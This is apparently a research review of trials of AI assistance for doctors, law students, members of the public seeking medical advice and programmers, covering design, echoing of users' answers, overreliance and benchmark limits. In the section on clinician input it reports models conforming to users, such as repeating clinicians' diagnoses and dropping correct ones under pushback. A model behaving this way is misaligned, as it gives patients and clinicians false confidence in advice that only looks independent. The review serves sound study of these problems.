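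The procedure had two versions. In the AI-second group, 43 clinicians first worked through each case with their usual references and filled in the grid. They then pasted the case and their own answers into the chat. The prompt instructed the model to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answers, and to give five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. The model then produced a table of all the candidate diagnoses, showing whether the clinician, the AI or both had proposed each one, with a short critique of the evidence for and against it. The clinicians could discuss any point with the chatbot, and had to revise or confirm their answers.

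In the AI-first group, 27 clinicians pasted in the case straight away and read the AI's diagnoses and next steps before filling in the grid. They could ask for the comparison table but didn't have to.

| Way of working | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician with usual references | 75% |
| Clinician with AI second | 82% |
| Clinician with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract reports a score of 90% for the AI alone, which is probably the median, since the discussion gives a median of 89.5%. The preprint, Everett and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), contains the same two figures. By either figure, the AI alone scored slightly higher than the clinicians who used it, though the difference could be due to chance.

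The gain over usual references was 6.8 points with the AI second (interval 4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 points with the AI first (4.7 to 15). The final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the grid closest to patient care, were worth only four of the 19 points but accounted for roughly half of the AI-second group's improvement. After these clinicians consulted the AI, their score on those four points rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The AI mainly helped with cases that the clinicians had first handled badly.

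The 75% in the table comes from the AI-second group's answers before they saw the AI. Their improvement is measured against those answers, and some of them might have corrected a mistake on a second look even without the AI. The AI-first group had no earlier answers, so its gain is measured against different people's answers.

No group in this trial used an ordinary chatbot, so Everett and colleagues have to compare their results with those of the earlier trial to argue that the structure made the difference. The baselines were similar. Doctors without AI scored 74% in one trial and 75% in the other, and the AI alone had a median of 92% in one and 89.5% in the other. They conclude that the improvement came from tailoring the model for collaboration, not from a better model.

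However, the doctors in the two trials also differed. In the earlier trial, in late 2023, 16% of the physicians used a chatbot at least weekly. A year later, in the trial of the structured system, 39% did. The later participants also watched a live demonstration of how to paste the whole case into the chat. If the main problem in the earlier trial was that physicians gave GPT-4 only part of the case, the demonstration might have fixed it even without a comparison table.

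The difference between the trials is also uncertain. The estimated benefit was 2 points for the open chatbot and 9.9 for the structured system with the AI first. Calculated roughly from the published intervals, the gap between them is about 8 points, with an interval from around zero to 16. For the AI-second version, the gap is about 5 points, with an interval from 2 points in favour of the chatbot to 11 in favour of the structured system. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to the open chatbot or the structured version of the same model, with the same demonstration, would be far more convincing than this comparison between trials.

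The clinicians liked the system, and nearly all (96% to 97%) agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. Because they were asked after all the cases, their answers don't show whether their confidence rose more when they were right, so the trial provides little evidence about calibration. Calibration is worth measuring because the AI left clinicians with a worse final diagnosis or plan in 12 cases.

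### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

The researcher who ran the sessions noticed that when clinicians pasted in their own answers, the AI's supposedly independent analysis often resembled those answers. Everett and colleagues checked this in a sample of 58 cases. The AI's list contained all three of a clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not been given the clinician's answers, and in 48% when it had. The prompt had instructed the model to do its own analysis first, but the clinician's answers were already in the conversation, and a language model's output depends on all the text it is given.

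This is the reverse of automation bias, with the machine's answer moving towards the person's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with different amounts of step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 21 versions. The researchers ran each of 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 20 times in each of three conditions. In the first, the model received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the right one, and sensible next steps. In the third, the researchers removed the right diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. Again, the prompt told the model to make its own analysis and not to mimic the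 clinician.

On average, expert input raised the rate at which the models included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, and misleading input lowered it by 5.4 points. The effects varied widely between models. Misleading input lowered GPT-4o's rate by 29.8 points but had essentially no effect on Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points without step-by-step reasoning but by only 2 to 4 points at its higher settings. But more reasoning did not help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell modestly at every setting, with no clear pattern.

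These two averages can make sharing one's thoughts with the AI look more useful than it is. The 20-point gain comes when the right diagnosis is already on the clinician's list. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain is simply the model repeating that diagnosis, which teaches the doctor little. The loss is only 5 points, but it comes when the clinician has missed the diagnosis, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

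Echoing also makes agreement less informative. Consider a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has a blood clot in the lung. A doctor is 70% sure of an answer, and the AI, working independently, is right 80% of the time. If the AI gives the same answer, Bayes' rule raises the doctor's probability to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

Now suppose that half of the time the AI simply repeats whatever the doctor wrote, and otherwise gives its own answer. It will agree with a right doctor 90% of the time and with a wrong one 60% of the time, so its agreement justifies only

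(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.78

The AI would also contradict a wrong doctor 40% of the time instead of 80%. A doctor who doesn't know about the echoing will feel 90% sure when they should be 78% sure. Lopez and colleagues similarly distinguish echoing from sycophancy. Echoing is harder for users to notice than flattery, because the chatbot's list of diagnoses looks independent even though it came partly from their own.

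The models repeated dangerous plans too. Clinicians rated each misleading next step for the harm it could do. Of the steps that could cause or hasten a patient's death, 78% appeared in GPT-4o's recommendations in at least one of the 20 runs, and 30% in more than half of them. For Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting, 11% appeared at least once. Many of the misleading steps appeared inconsistently across runs, so keeping only those that came up in more than half of the runs removed most of them. On average across the models, the share of potentially fatal steps that were recommended fell from 32% to 5%. The filter also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps.

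A simpler remedy was to precede the clinician's input with a sentence expressing a lack of confidence in it. In the three models tested this way, the sentence restored the accuracy lost to misleading input and preserved the benefit of expert input. Doctors often don't know when they are wrong, so software would have to add the sentence every time, even when the doctor feels sure.

Arguing with the model doesn't solve the problem either. Lopez and colleagues also tested what happened when a simulated clinician challenged the model's final diagnosis. GPT-4o always switched to the right diagnosis when the clinician argued for it, but it also dropped a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning dropped a right diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but it switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one only about 27% of the time. GPT-4o's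 agreement after a challenge is therefore almost worthless as evidence that the doctor is right, and GPT-5 may keep a wrong diagnosis even when the doctor argues for the right one.

For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's diagnoses before entering any of the clinician's. Telling the model to think independently is a poor substitute, since the structured system already had that instruction. A more reliable method would be to run the model on the case alone, save its list of diagnoses, and then compare the list with the doctor's answers in a separate conversation. The comparison could still favour the doctor, but it could be checked against the original list. The doctor wouldn't have to see the AI's answer first, because the software could hide the list until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

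### Before or after the doctor decides

Whether it is a good idea to hide an AI's advice at first depends on what people do with the advice when they see it later. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates next to the image from the start. The other eight made a provisional decision on every finding, clicked a button to see the estimates, and could then change their answers.

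The AI displayed a red triangle next to any finding it rated at least 60% likely. Findings just above and just below that threshold should look nearly the same to a radiologist, so a jump in the reporting rate there is a good measure of the triangle's influence. Radiologists who saw the AI's ratings from the start reported 20% of the findings rated from 55% to 59% and 48% of those rated from 60% to 65%. In the group that decided first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The triangle influenced both groups, but its effect was about twice as large in the group that saw the ratings from the start.

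Radiologists who had already decided rarely changed their minds. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. Here, cognitive forcing seems to have made people more attached to their provisional answers. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and were more likely to feel that it slowed them down, though the average time per image was about 190 seconds in both groups.

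Overall accuracy was 91% when the AI's estimates came first and 90% when they came second, while the AI alone was right 94% of the time. These percentages look better than they are, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing at all would have been right 93% of the time. The agreement and recovery rates are more useful. For findings on which radiologists usually agree, they were:

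| When the AI's estimates appeared | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With the image | 96% | 62% |
| After a provisional decision | 94% | 66% |

Showing radiologists the AI's estimates late protected them a little from its mistakes but also made them benefit less from its good advice. On these figures, showing the estimates immediately gives better results if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the exact threshold means little.

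A more recent study by Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, found the opposite pattern of agreement. They built a system called PULSE that drafts several lists of diagnoses, merges them, looks up articles in the medical database PubMed and returns a final list. They tested it on 82 difficult hormone-related cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then saw PULSE's output and could revise their diagnoses. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output next to the case from the start, which the paper calls "co-pilot" mode.

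Doctors who saw PULSE only after making their own diagnosis had similar accuracy to those who had it from the start. They put the right diagnosis first on the list in 48% to 56% of cases, compared with 45% to 62% for the others. But their final diagnoses were closer to PULSE's. When PULSE and the doctor were compared, only one of the two was right in 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the doctor, compared with 12% to 37% for doctors who had PULSE throughout. The doctors who saw PULSE afterwards corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses, so they were far more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists.

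The AI's advantage over its users may explain the contrast. PULSE ranked the right diagnosis first in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for the junior specialists working alone. Many of these diseases affect fewer than one person in 100,000, so the doctors probably knew when they were guessing. The radiologists were looking at familiar kinds of images and had reason to think their first impression was as good as the AI's. Individual habits could also explain much of the difference, since one group had five doctors and the other had six.

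The trial of the structured GPT-4 system gives some support for showing the AI's answer first. Clinicians in the AI-first group scored 3 points higher overall than those in the AI-second group, a difference that could easily be chance. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1.1 to 16). These clinicians may have deferred more to the AI, but they also saw AI answers that their own answers had not influenced. Giving the AI only the case in both groups would separate these two explanations.

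### A copilot in the consultation

All of these experiments gave doctors the relevant facts in advance. In practice, a doctor has to find out the patient's symptoms, and the suspected diagnosis determines the next question. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a later trial of open access to GPT-4, gave 92 physicians five cases about how to care for a patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports that the information in that trial came in stages and that the chatbot produced a modest improvement. An open chatbot can therefore be more helpful than it was in the first trial.

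Cusacovich and colleagues tested a commercial AI assistant during spoken consultations. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each saw 20 simulated patients, voiced by GPT-4o, with conditions that are easy to miss. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the assistant transcribed the conversation and showed the doctor a changing list of possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to do. It ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of the same model, and drew on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. The doctors didn't have to type anything, which avoided the problem of incomplete prompts.

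At the end of each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). The benefit was less certain for the doctor's first choice, at 9.2 points with an interval from 1 point worse to 20 points better. Counting all three diagnoses is the more generous test, because a doctor can easily add the copilot's suggestion second or third while keeping their own first choice. Consultations took about 11% longer with the copilot.

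The trial also has a useful feature that the mammography experiment lacked. The copilot ran in the background even when the doctor could not see it, which shows how often doctors would have made the same mistake without its help. The published counts give the following comparison:

| Copilot's leading suggestion | Outcome | Doctor could see it | Doctor could not see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Doctor put it first | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
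| Wrong | Doctor put it first | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Wrong | Doctor's first diagnosis was right | 6 of 51 (12%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |

Doctors who couldn't see the copilot's wrong suggestions still made the same mistakes 40% of the time. The figure was about 17 points higher when the suggestions were visible, so most of the agreement with them would probably have happened anyway. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .09), so the researchers call it a possible sign of overreliance.

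Two other comparisons in the table make the sign more worrying. Seeing the suggestion raised agreement with it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, which gives no indication that doctors could tell the difference. The bottom row suggests that a wrong suggestion displaced right answers as well as other wrong ones, though the numbers in that row are small and are calculated from the total of right first diagnoses in each group. The copilot also worked from a different conversation each time, partly determined by the doctor's questions. A doctor who suspects heartburn will ask about meals, and the transcript will make heartburn look more likely to the AI as well.

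The copilot helped most on the hardest cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and seemed to do slight harm on the easiest, where it fell by 8. This pattern is partly an artefact of how the researchers defined difficulty. They called a case hard if doctors without the copilot had done badly on it. Those doctors had simply been unlucky on some of these cases, so the other group would have scored higher on them even without the copilot.

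Doctors without the copilot also couldn't look anything up, even guidelines, so the trial probably overstates what the tool would add in a real clinic. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the copilot. The copilot combined a different way of delivering advice with a library of guidelines, but the trial compared it only with no AI. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the doctors would have done worse with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window.

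### A legal research tool and a reasoning model

General chatbots pose an additional problem for lawyers because they sometimes make up cases. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared two possible solutions in a randomized trial in which upper-level law students completed six legal tasks. One was Vincent AI, a legal research tool that retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The other was OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model that works through a problem step by step before answering. For comparison, students also did tasks without AI.

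Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work. In earlier research, GPT-4 had mostly made people faster. For example, in a 2024 experiment with 59 law students, which *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises, GPT-4 saved a lot of drafting time but changed the quality little. In the newer trial, the tools also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. The students benefited most on complex work, such as writing a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

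The reasoning model made the students' analysis deeper. Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations, such as invented cases and facts, and the paper's abstract reports this only for Vincent AI. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that combining retrieval with a reasoning model might work better than either alone.

Vincent AI, a specialised legal tool, and o1-preview, a general chatbot, differed in their models, access to legal sources and interfaces. If students using Vincent AI invented fewer cases, the reason could be that the tool retrieved real ones, that links to sources made checking easier, or that its model was less prone to making things up. To find out which, researchers would have to give o1-preview the same legal database, or put Vincent AI's model in a plain chat window.

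One of the researchers argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that AI should be judged by whether lawyers who use it outperform comparable lawyers who don't. The trial is good evidence for a law firm deciding whether to buy either product, but it is less helpful to someone designing one. Some people can also do worse even when the average improves. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz described later research in which stronger writers sometimes produced worse work after using AI to revise it. They may have been tired, short of time or too deferential to the AI.

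*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes a 2024 experiment that comes closer to testing the effect of design. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to read with help from AI. The students finished 30% faster, with no measurable loss of quality, when the AI highlighted passages in the complaint. AI summaries made their work neither faster nor better.

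A likely explanation is that highlights are quick to check. A student who doubts one can read the sentence around it, while checking a summary may require rereading the whole complaint. Highlights can still mislead by leaving out an important passage, as the breast-screening AI did when it failed to flag a cancer. This would show up in the students' work only if the AI had missed something in the complaints.

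## Members of the public asking a chatbot about symptoms

Unlike the doctors and law students in these trials, most people who ask a chatbot about symptoms haven't been trained to recognise which facts matter. In a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was that they wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

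Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people decide where to seek care with a chatbot's help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right place to seek care in each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. Then 1,298 adults in the UK imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios. They chose one of five options, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Naming at least one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct.

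The researchers randomly gave participants one of three models in the same plain chat window: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

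### Two leaks

Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full text of each scenario, with no user in between, and searched the users' conversations for relevant conditions.

| Model | Relevant condition, given the full scenario | Relevant condition, in conversation with a user | Right place to seek care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
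| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Chatbot users then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. People in the control group, who used a search engine, did better. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a rate of roughly 40% to 50%.

The average rate at which a relevant condition was identified fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the user's answer. The second drop doesn't simply follow from the first, since Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions on average. The differences between models were small, though.

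Part of the second loss comes from the scoring, which favours long lists because one correct condition is enough. Suppose a chatbot suggests two conditions, one of them right, and the user writes down only one, picked at random. The chatbot scores 100% and the user averages 50%, although the user has not rejected anything on purpose.

The choice of where to seek care doesn't have this problem, and it matters more to a patient. About 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and none of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group. People in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors recommended. The models themselves averaged only 56.3% when given the full scenario, so even users who passed on every symptom and followed the advice exactly would have gained only about 13 points. Adam Mahdi, who led the laboratory behind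 the study, told Science News, in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, that the AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it, which is a better description of the results for naming conditions than of those for judging urgency.

### What people typed

The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out how the information went missing. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. One person with the symptoms of gallstones did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The user mentioned more symptoms later in seven of these 16 conversations, sometimes because the model asked, but never did in the other nine.

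Several users mostly asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress. A question like this prompts the model to discuss stress and makes it less likely to mention conditions the user hasn't thought of.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single irrelevant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model advised a user in the UK to call a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

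In the most alarming example, two people described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The reply to one recommended emergency care, while the reply to the other recommended lying down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between similar messages, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. A doctor would have asked the other person about this. The model should have recognised the danger anyway, but the second person's message also lacked important information.

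Some users reached the right conclusion despite an error in the conversation. One user with kidney-stone pain did so after correcting Llama 3, which had misread the symptoms. Thirty conversations are enough to show that all of these things happen, but too few to estimate how much each contributed to the overall loss.

### Choosing among the suggestions

The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users were only slightly better than chance at identifying the correct ones.

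If users had copied down everything the chatbot suggested, they would have named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, twice as often as they did, so they were not simply deferring to it. They did not generally distrust the chatbots either. They reported relying on them, and the GPT-4o group was more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, despite having done worse at naming conditions.

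Two users appear to have treated the chatbot like a person when they made their choice, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another user withheld a symptom to test whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted it. This is a sensible way to check advice, but it gives the model less information.

Users without medical training had little basis for telling the right suggestions from the wrong ones. A chatbot that explained which condition was most likely and which symptom would rule out the others might have helped more than one that offered a longer list of possible conditions.

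### Exams and simulated patients

Developers usually test medical models on exam questions. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions from MedQA that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly reached the 60% needed to pass. But in several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

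An exam question doesn't test whether members of the public can describe their symptoms to a chatbot or use its answer. The examiner has already picked out the symptoms that matter and written them down in medical language. The model only has to choose from a few options, and nobody has to understand its answer and act on it.

Simulated patients did not behave like real people, although they seem like a better test because they have to hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use lay language and act as if it had no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, far better than real people did. They were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong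 care, while real people given the same scenario disagreed with each other.

The simulation also did not show which scenarios real users would find hard. Its scores only weakly predicted people's choices of care and had no clear relationship with the conditions they named, although ten scenarios per model are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Still, a developer who relied on the simulation would have greatly overestimated the tool's accuracy. A likely reason is that a language model playing a patient describes its symptoms more completely than a person would. It may also recognise the right diagnosis, because instructing it to have no medical knowledge does not remove that knowledge.

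### Patients who have already decided

Simulations can still isolate one kind of behaviour and measure how a model responds to it. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who already believe a wrong diagnosis. They turned 1,273 exam cases into three-round conversations, with GPT-4o-mini playing the patient. A neutral patient described the case. A biased patient kept the facts but stressed whatever supported a plausible wrong answer, and stuck to that answer throughout. The model being tested then chose one of four options, so guessing would score 25%.

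The researchers also tried handing the finished conversation to o1-mini, a reasoning model, which then made the diagnosis.

| Model talking to the patient | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Biased patient, diagnosis by o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 67.3% |
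| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 65.8% |

With neutral patients, every model scored within six points of its result on the original exam questions. Given the Oxford trial, this looks more like another sign that simulated patients communicate too well than evidence that conversation is harmless.

With biased patients, accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points, and many of the errors matched the patient's own theory, including 81% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 47% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with the one-third expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. That baseline is too low, because they deliberately gave the patient the most tempting wrong option, which a model would choose more often even without encouragement. The patient's influence may therefore explain little of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 47%,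 but the drop in accuracy doesn't depend on this comparison.

Warning the models about bias in the prompt had mixed effects, from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 7.8. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects helped every model a little. Bringing in o1-mini helped much more, except with GPT-4o. Some of that gain came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis, since it also raised scores with neutral patients.

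When o1-mini held the conversation itself, it got 85.1% of the biased cases right, at least nine percentage points more than when it diagnosed from another model's conversation. Using a stronger model only for the diagnosis therefore did not fully make up for a weaker model's history-taking. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the weaker models reinforced the patient's story as they took the history.

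These patients were unusually stubborn, and some used phrases such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve". Real patients are likely to be vaguer and easier to talk out of an idea. The AI's diagnosis also drifts towards one that a doctor has typed in, but that diagnosis is at least a trained person's guess.

### Newer models

The participants in the Oxford trial were playing patients. Unlike real patients, they had the symptoms in front of them in writing. They also felt no pain and earned £2.25 whatever they decided. A frightened person might describe symptoms either more carefully or less carefully. The three models are also old, since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

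ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, made serious errors even when it had all the information it needed. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) entered complete written cases and asked how urgently the patient needed care. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Those 64 responses covered only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors involved an asthma attack. It made no such errors in another 128 responses about textbook emergencies, such as strokes. The test had no human users, so it didn't measure information lost between user and chatbot, but it suggests that a chatbot can misjudge urgency even when no information is lost.

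Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, looked at the start of the conversation. In July 2026, they sent short, misspelled messages, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning", to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, although most of the 12 replies also asked questions.

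A short instruction to ask questions first brought the 9 down to zero, but it did not ensure that the model asked the right ones. The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can be life-threatening. When a simulated patient revealed facts only if asked, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and none of three with it. All the models recognised the danger once the patient mentioned the insulin. The test used only four cases, with one run per model and condition, but it shows that a chatbot can ask several reasonable questions without asking the one that would reveal the danger.

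### Chatbots that ask for the missing symptoms

None of the chat interfaces in the Oxford trial was designed to question users, so the trial can't show whether a different design would have drawn out the details they left out. Google researchers have since tried several designs. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that people will answer a chatbot's questions about their own health, but only if they notice them. When the questions appeared within long replies, only one of ten participants answered any directly. One took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". The researchers then put the questions in the main column and the current best answer in a second column beside it.

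The researchers compared this version with an ordinary chatbot running Gemini 2.5 Flash in a test with 130 people. People found the questioning version more helpful and better tailored to them, and talked to it for longer about their symptoms. The earlier coaching copilot annoyed some users by asking questions without ever giving an answer. This version's questions led to an answer, which may be why people put up with them. But the researchers had changed the model's training as well as the layout, and they measured satisfaction rather than accuracy.

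A form can also collect symptoms that users leave out. Infermedica, a company, offers a symptom checker as either a fixed-format questionnaire or a conversation, both using the same medical reasoning engine. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions. In 116,890 completed sessions, the conversation collected slightly more symptoms and risk factors (a median of 36 against 32) but took almost twice as long. Only 54% of people who started the conversation finished it, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. Users chose which version to use, and the researchers work for the company. They did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra symptoms were useful.

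*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that interviewing users helps. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people in the United States described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned chatbots. All five ran on Google's Gemini but had different instructions. One behaved like an ordinary chatbot and let the user lead. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible conditions. Two of these covered the standard questions a doctor asks, such as when the problem started and what makes it worse, and the other two chose their own questions.

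The researchers counted a list as accurate if one of its top five conditions matched the diagnosis the person reported getting from a health professional. Chatbots that asked standard questions were accurate 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Breda and colleagues report that interviewing made the lists 27.57% more accurate on average than the ordinary chat. The ordinary chat was therefore accurate about 47% of the time if they mean percentage points, or about 59% if they mean a relative gain. All four interviewing chatbots were significantly more accurate than the ordinary chat.

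The users were real patients and the underlying model was the same, so this is much stronger evidence about design than a comparison between two products. One weakness is that only about a third of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled completed a conversation. If the interviews put off people with vague or complicated symptoms, those who remained would have been easier to diagnose.

The trial also measured only the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it or where they went for care, so it addresses only the first leak. A list of five conditions could even make the second leak worse, since people in the Oxford trial had trouble choosing when the chatbot mentioned about two.

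## Programmers with code completion, chat and agents

Programmers who doubt a piece of AI-written code can run it, whereas a patient at home has no easy way to test a chatbot's diagnosis. Programmers also get AI help in several forms, from suggestions at the cursor to agents that work unattended, and the form affects how much of the AI's work they look at and when.

### What there is to inspect

Code completion works like the grey suggestions in a word processor, showing the AI's work a few lines at a time. The surrounding code is in view, so a wrong variable name is easy to spot. But suggestions can break off in the middle of a function, which makes it harder to tell how the function would continue.

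A chat assistant replies with a block of code and usually an explanation. The programmer has to copy the code, find the right place for it and make it fit. This takes some attention, though people can paste code without reading it.

An agent that edits files presents a diff, a list of the lines it has added and removed. The programmer can review the diff file by file or accept everything with one click. In some tools, typing the next request also accepts the changes. More independent agents run the code and fix their own errors, so the first thing the programmer sees may be a working program. The obvious check is then to try the program, and reading the code becomes an extra job.

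Many agents also ask permission before they run a command, such as one that deletes files. These prompts protect the computer and its data, but approving one is not evidence that the code is correct.

### Completion against chat

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared completion with chat in *The RealHumanEval*, a study of 243 people, most of them computer science students. Each had 35 minutes to finish as many short coding tasks as possible, with completion, a chat window or no AI. The researchers used seven models: completion and chat versions of GPT-3.5 and of a small and a large CodeLlama, plus GPT-4o in chat only. The two versions of each model were not identical, but they scored similarly on coding benchmarks (automatically marked sets of programming problems), so the comparison comes close to changing only the interface.

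People with code completion performed about as well as people with chat, but rated the AI as significantly less helpful. Most groups had 25 to 35 members, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in performance. People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. With results from both interfaces combined, GPT-3.5 cut this by 78 seconds, but no model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

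Chat may have seemed more helpful because it answered only when asked. Completions also appeared without a request when the user stopped typing for two seconds, and some people said these suggestions broke their train of thought. Participants accepted 11.3% of suggestions overall, but were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept one they had requested with a keystroke. People probably request a suggestion when they are stuck, so the higher rate doesn't mean requesting one makes them less critical.

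Acceptance rates were also a poor guide to a model's usefulness. People accepted 5% of suggestions from the large CodeLlama and 9% from the small one, although the large model's users worked faster. Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. Accepted suggestions from the large model were more likely to still be in the code shortly afterwards than those from the small one.

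Gains in speed were not proportional to gains in benchmark scores either. In chat, the large CodeLlama scored 19% higher than the small one on a standard benchmark, and its users were 22.8% faster (interval 2.8 to 38.7). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the large CodeLlama, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with an interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. GPT-4o's users were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5's, though the researchers added that group later, without random assignment.

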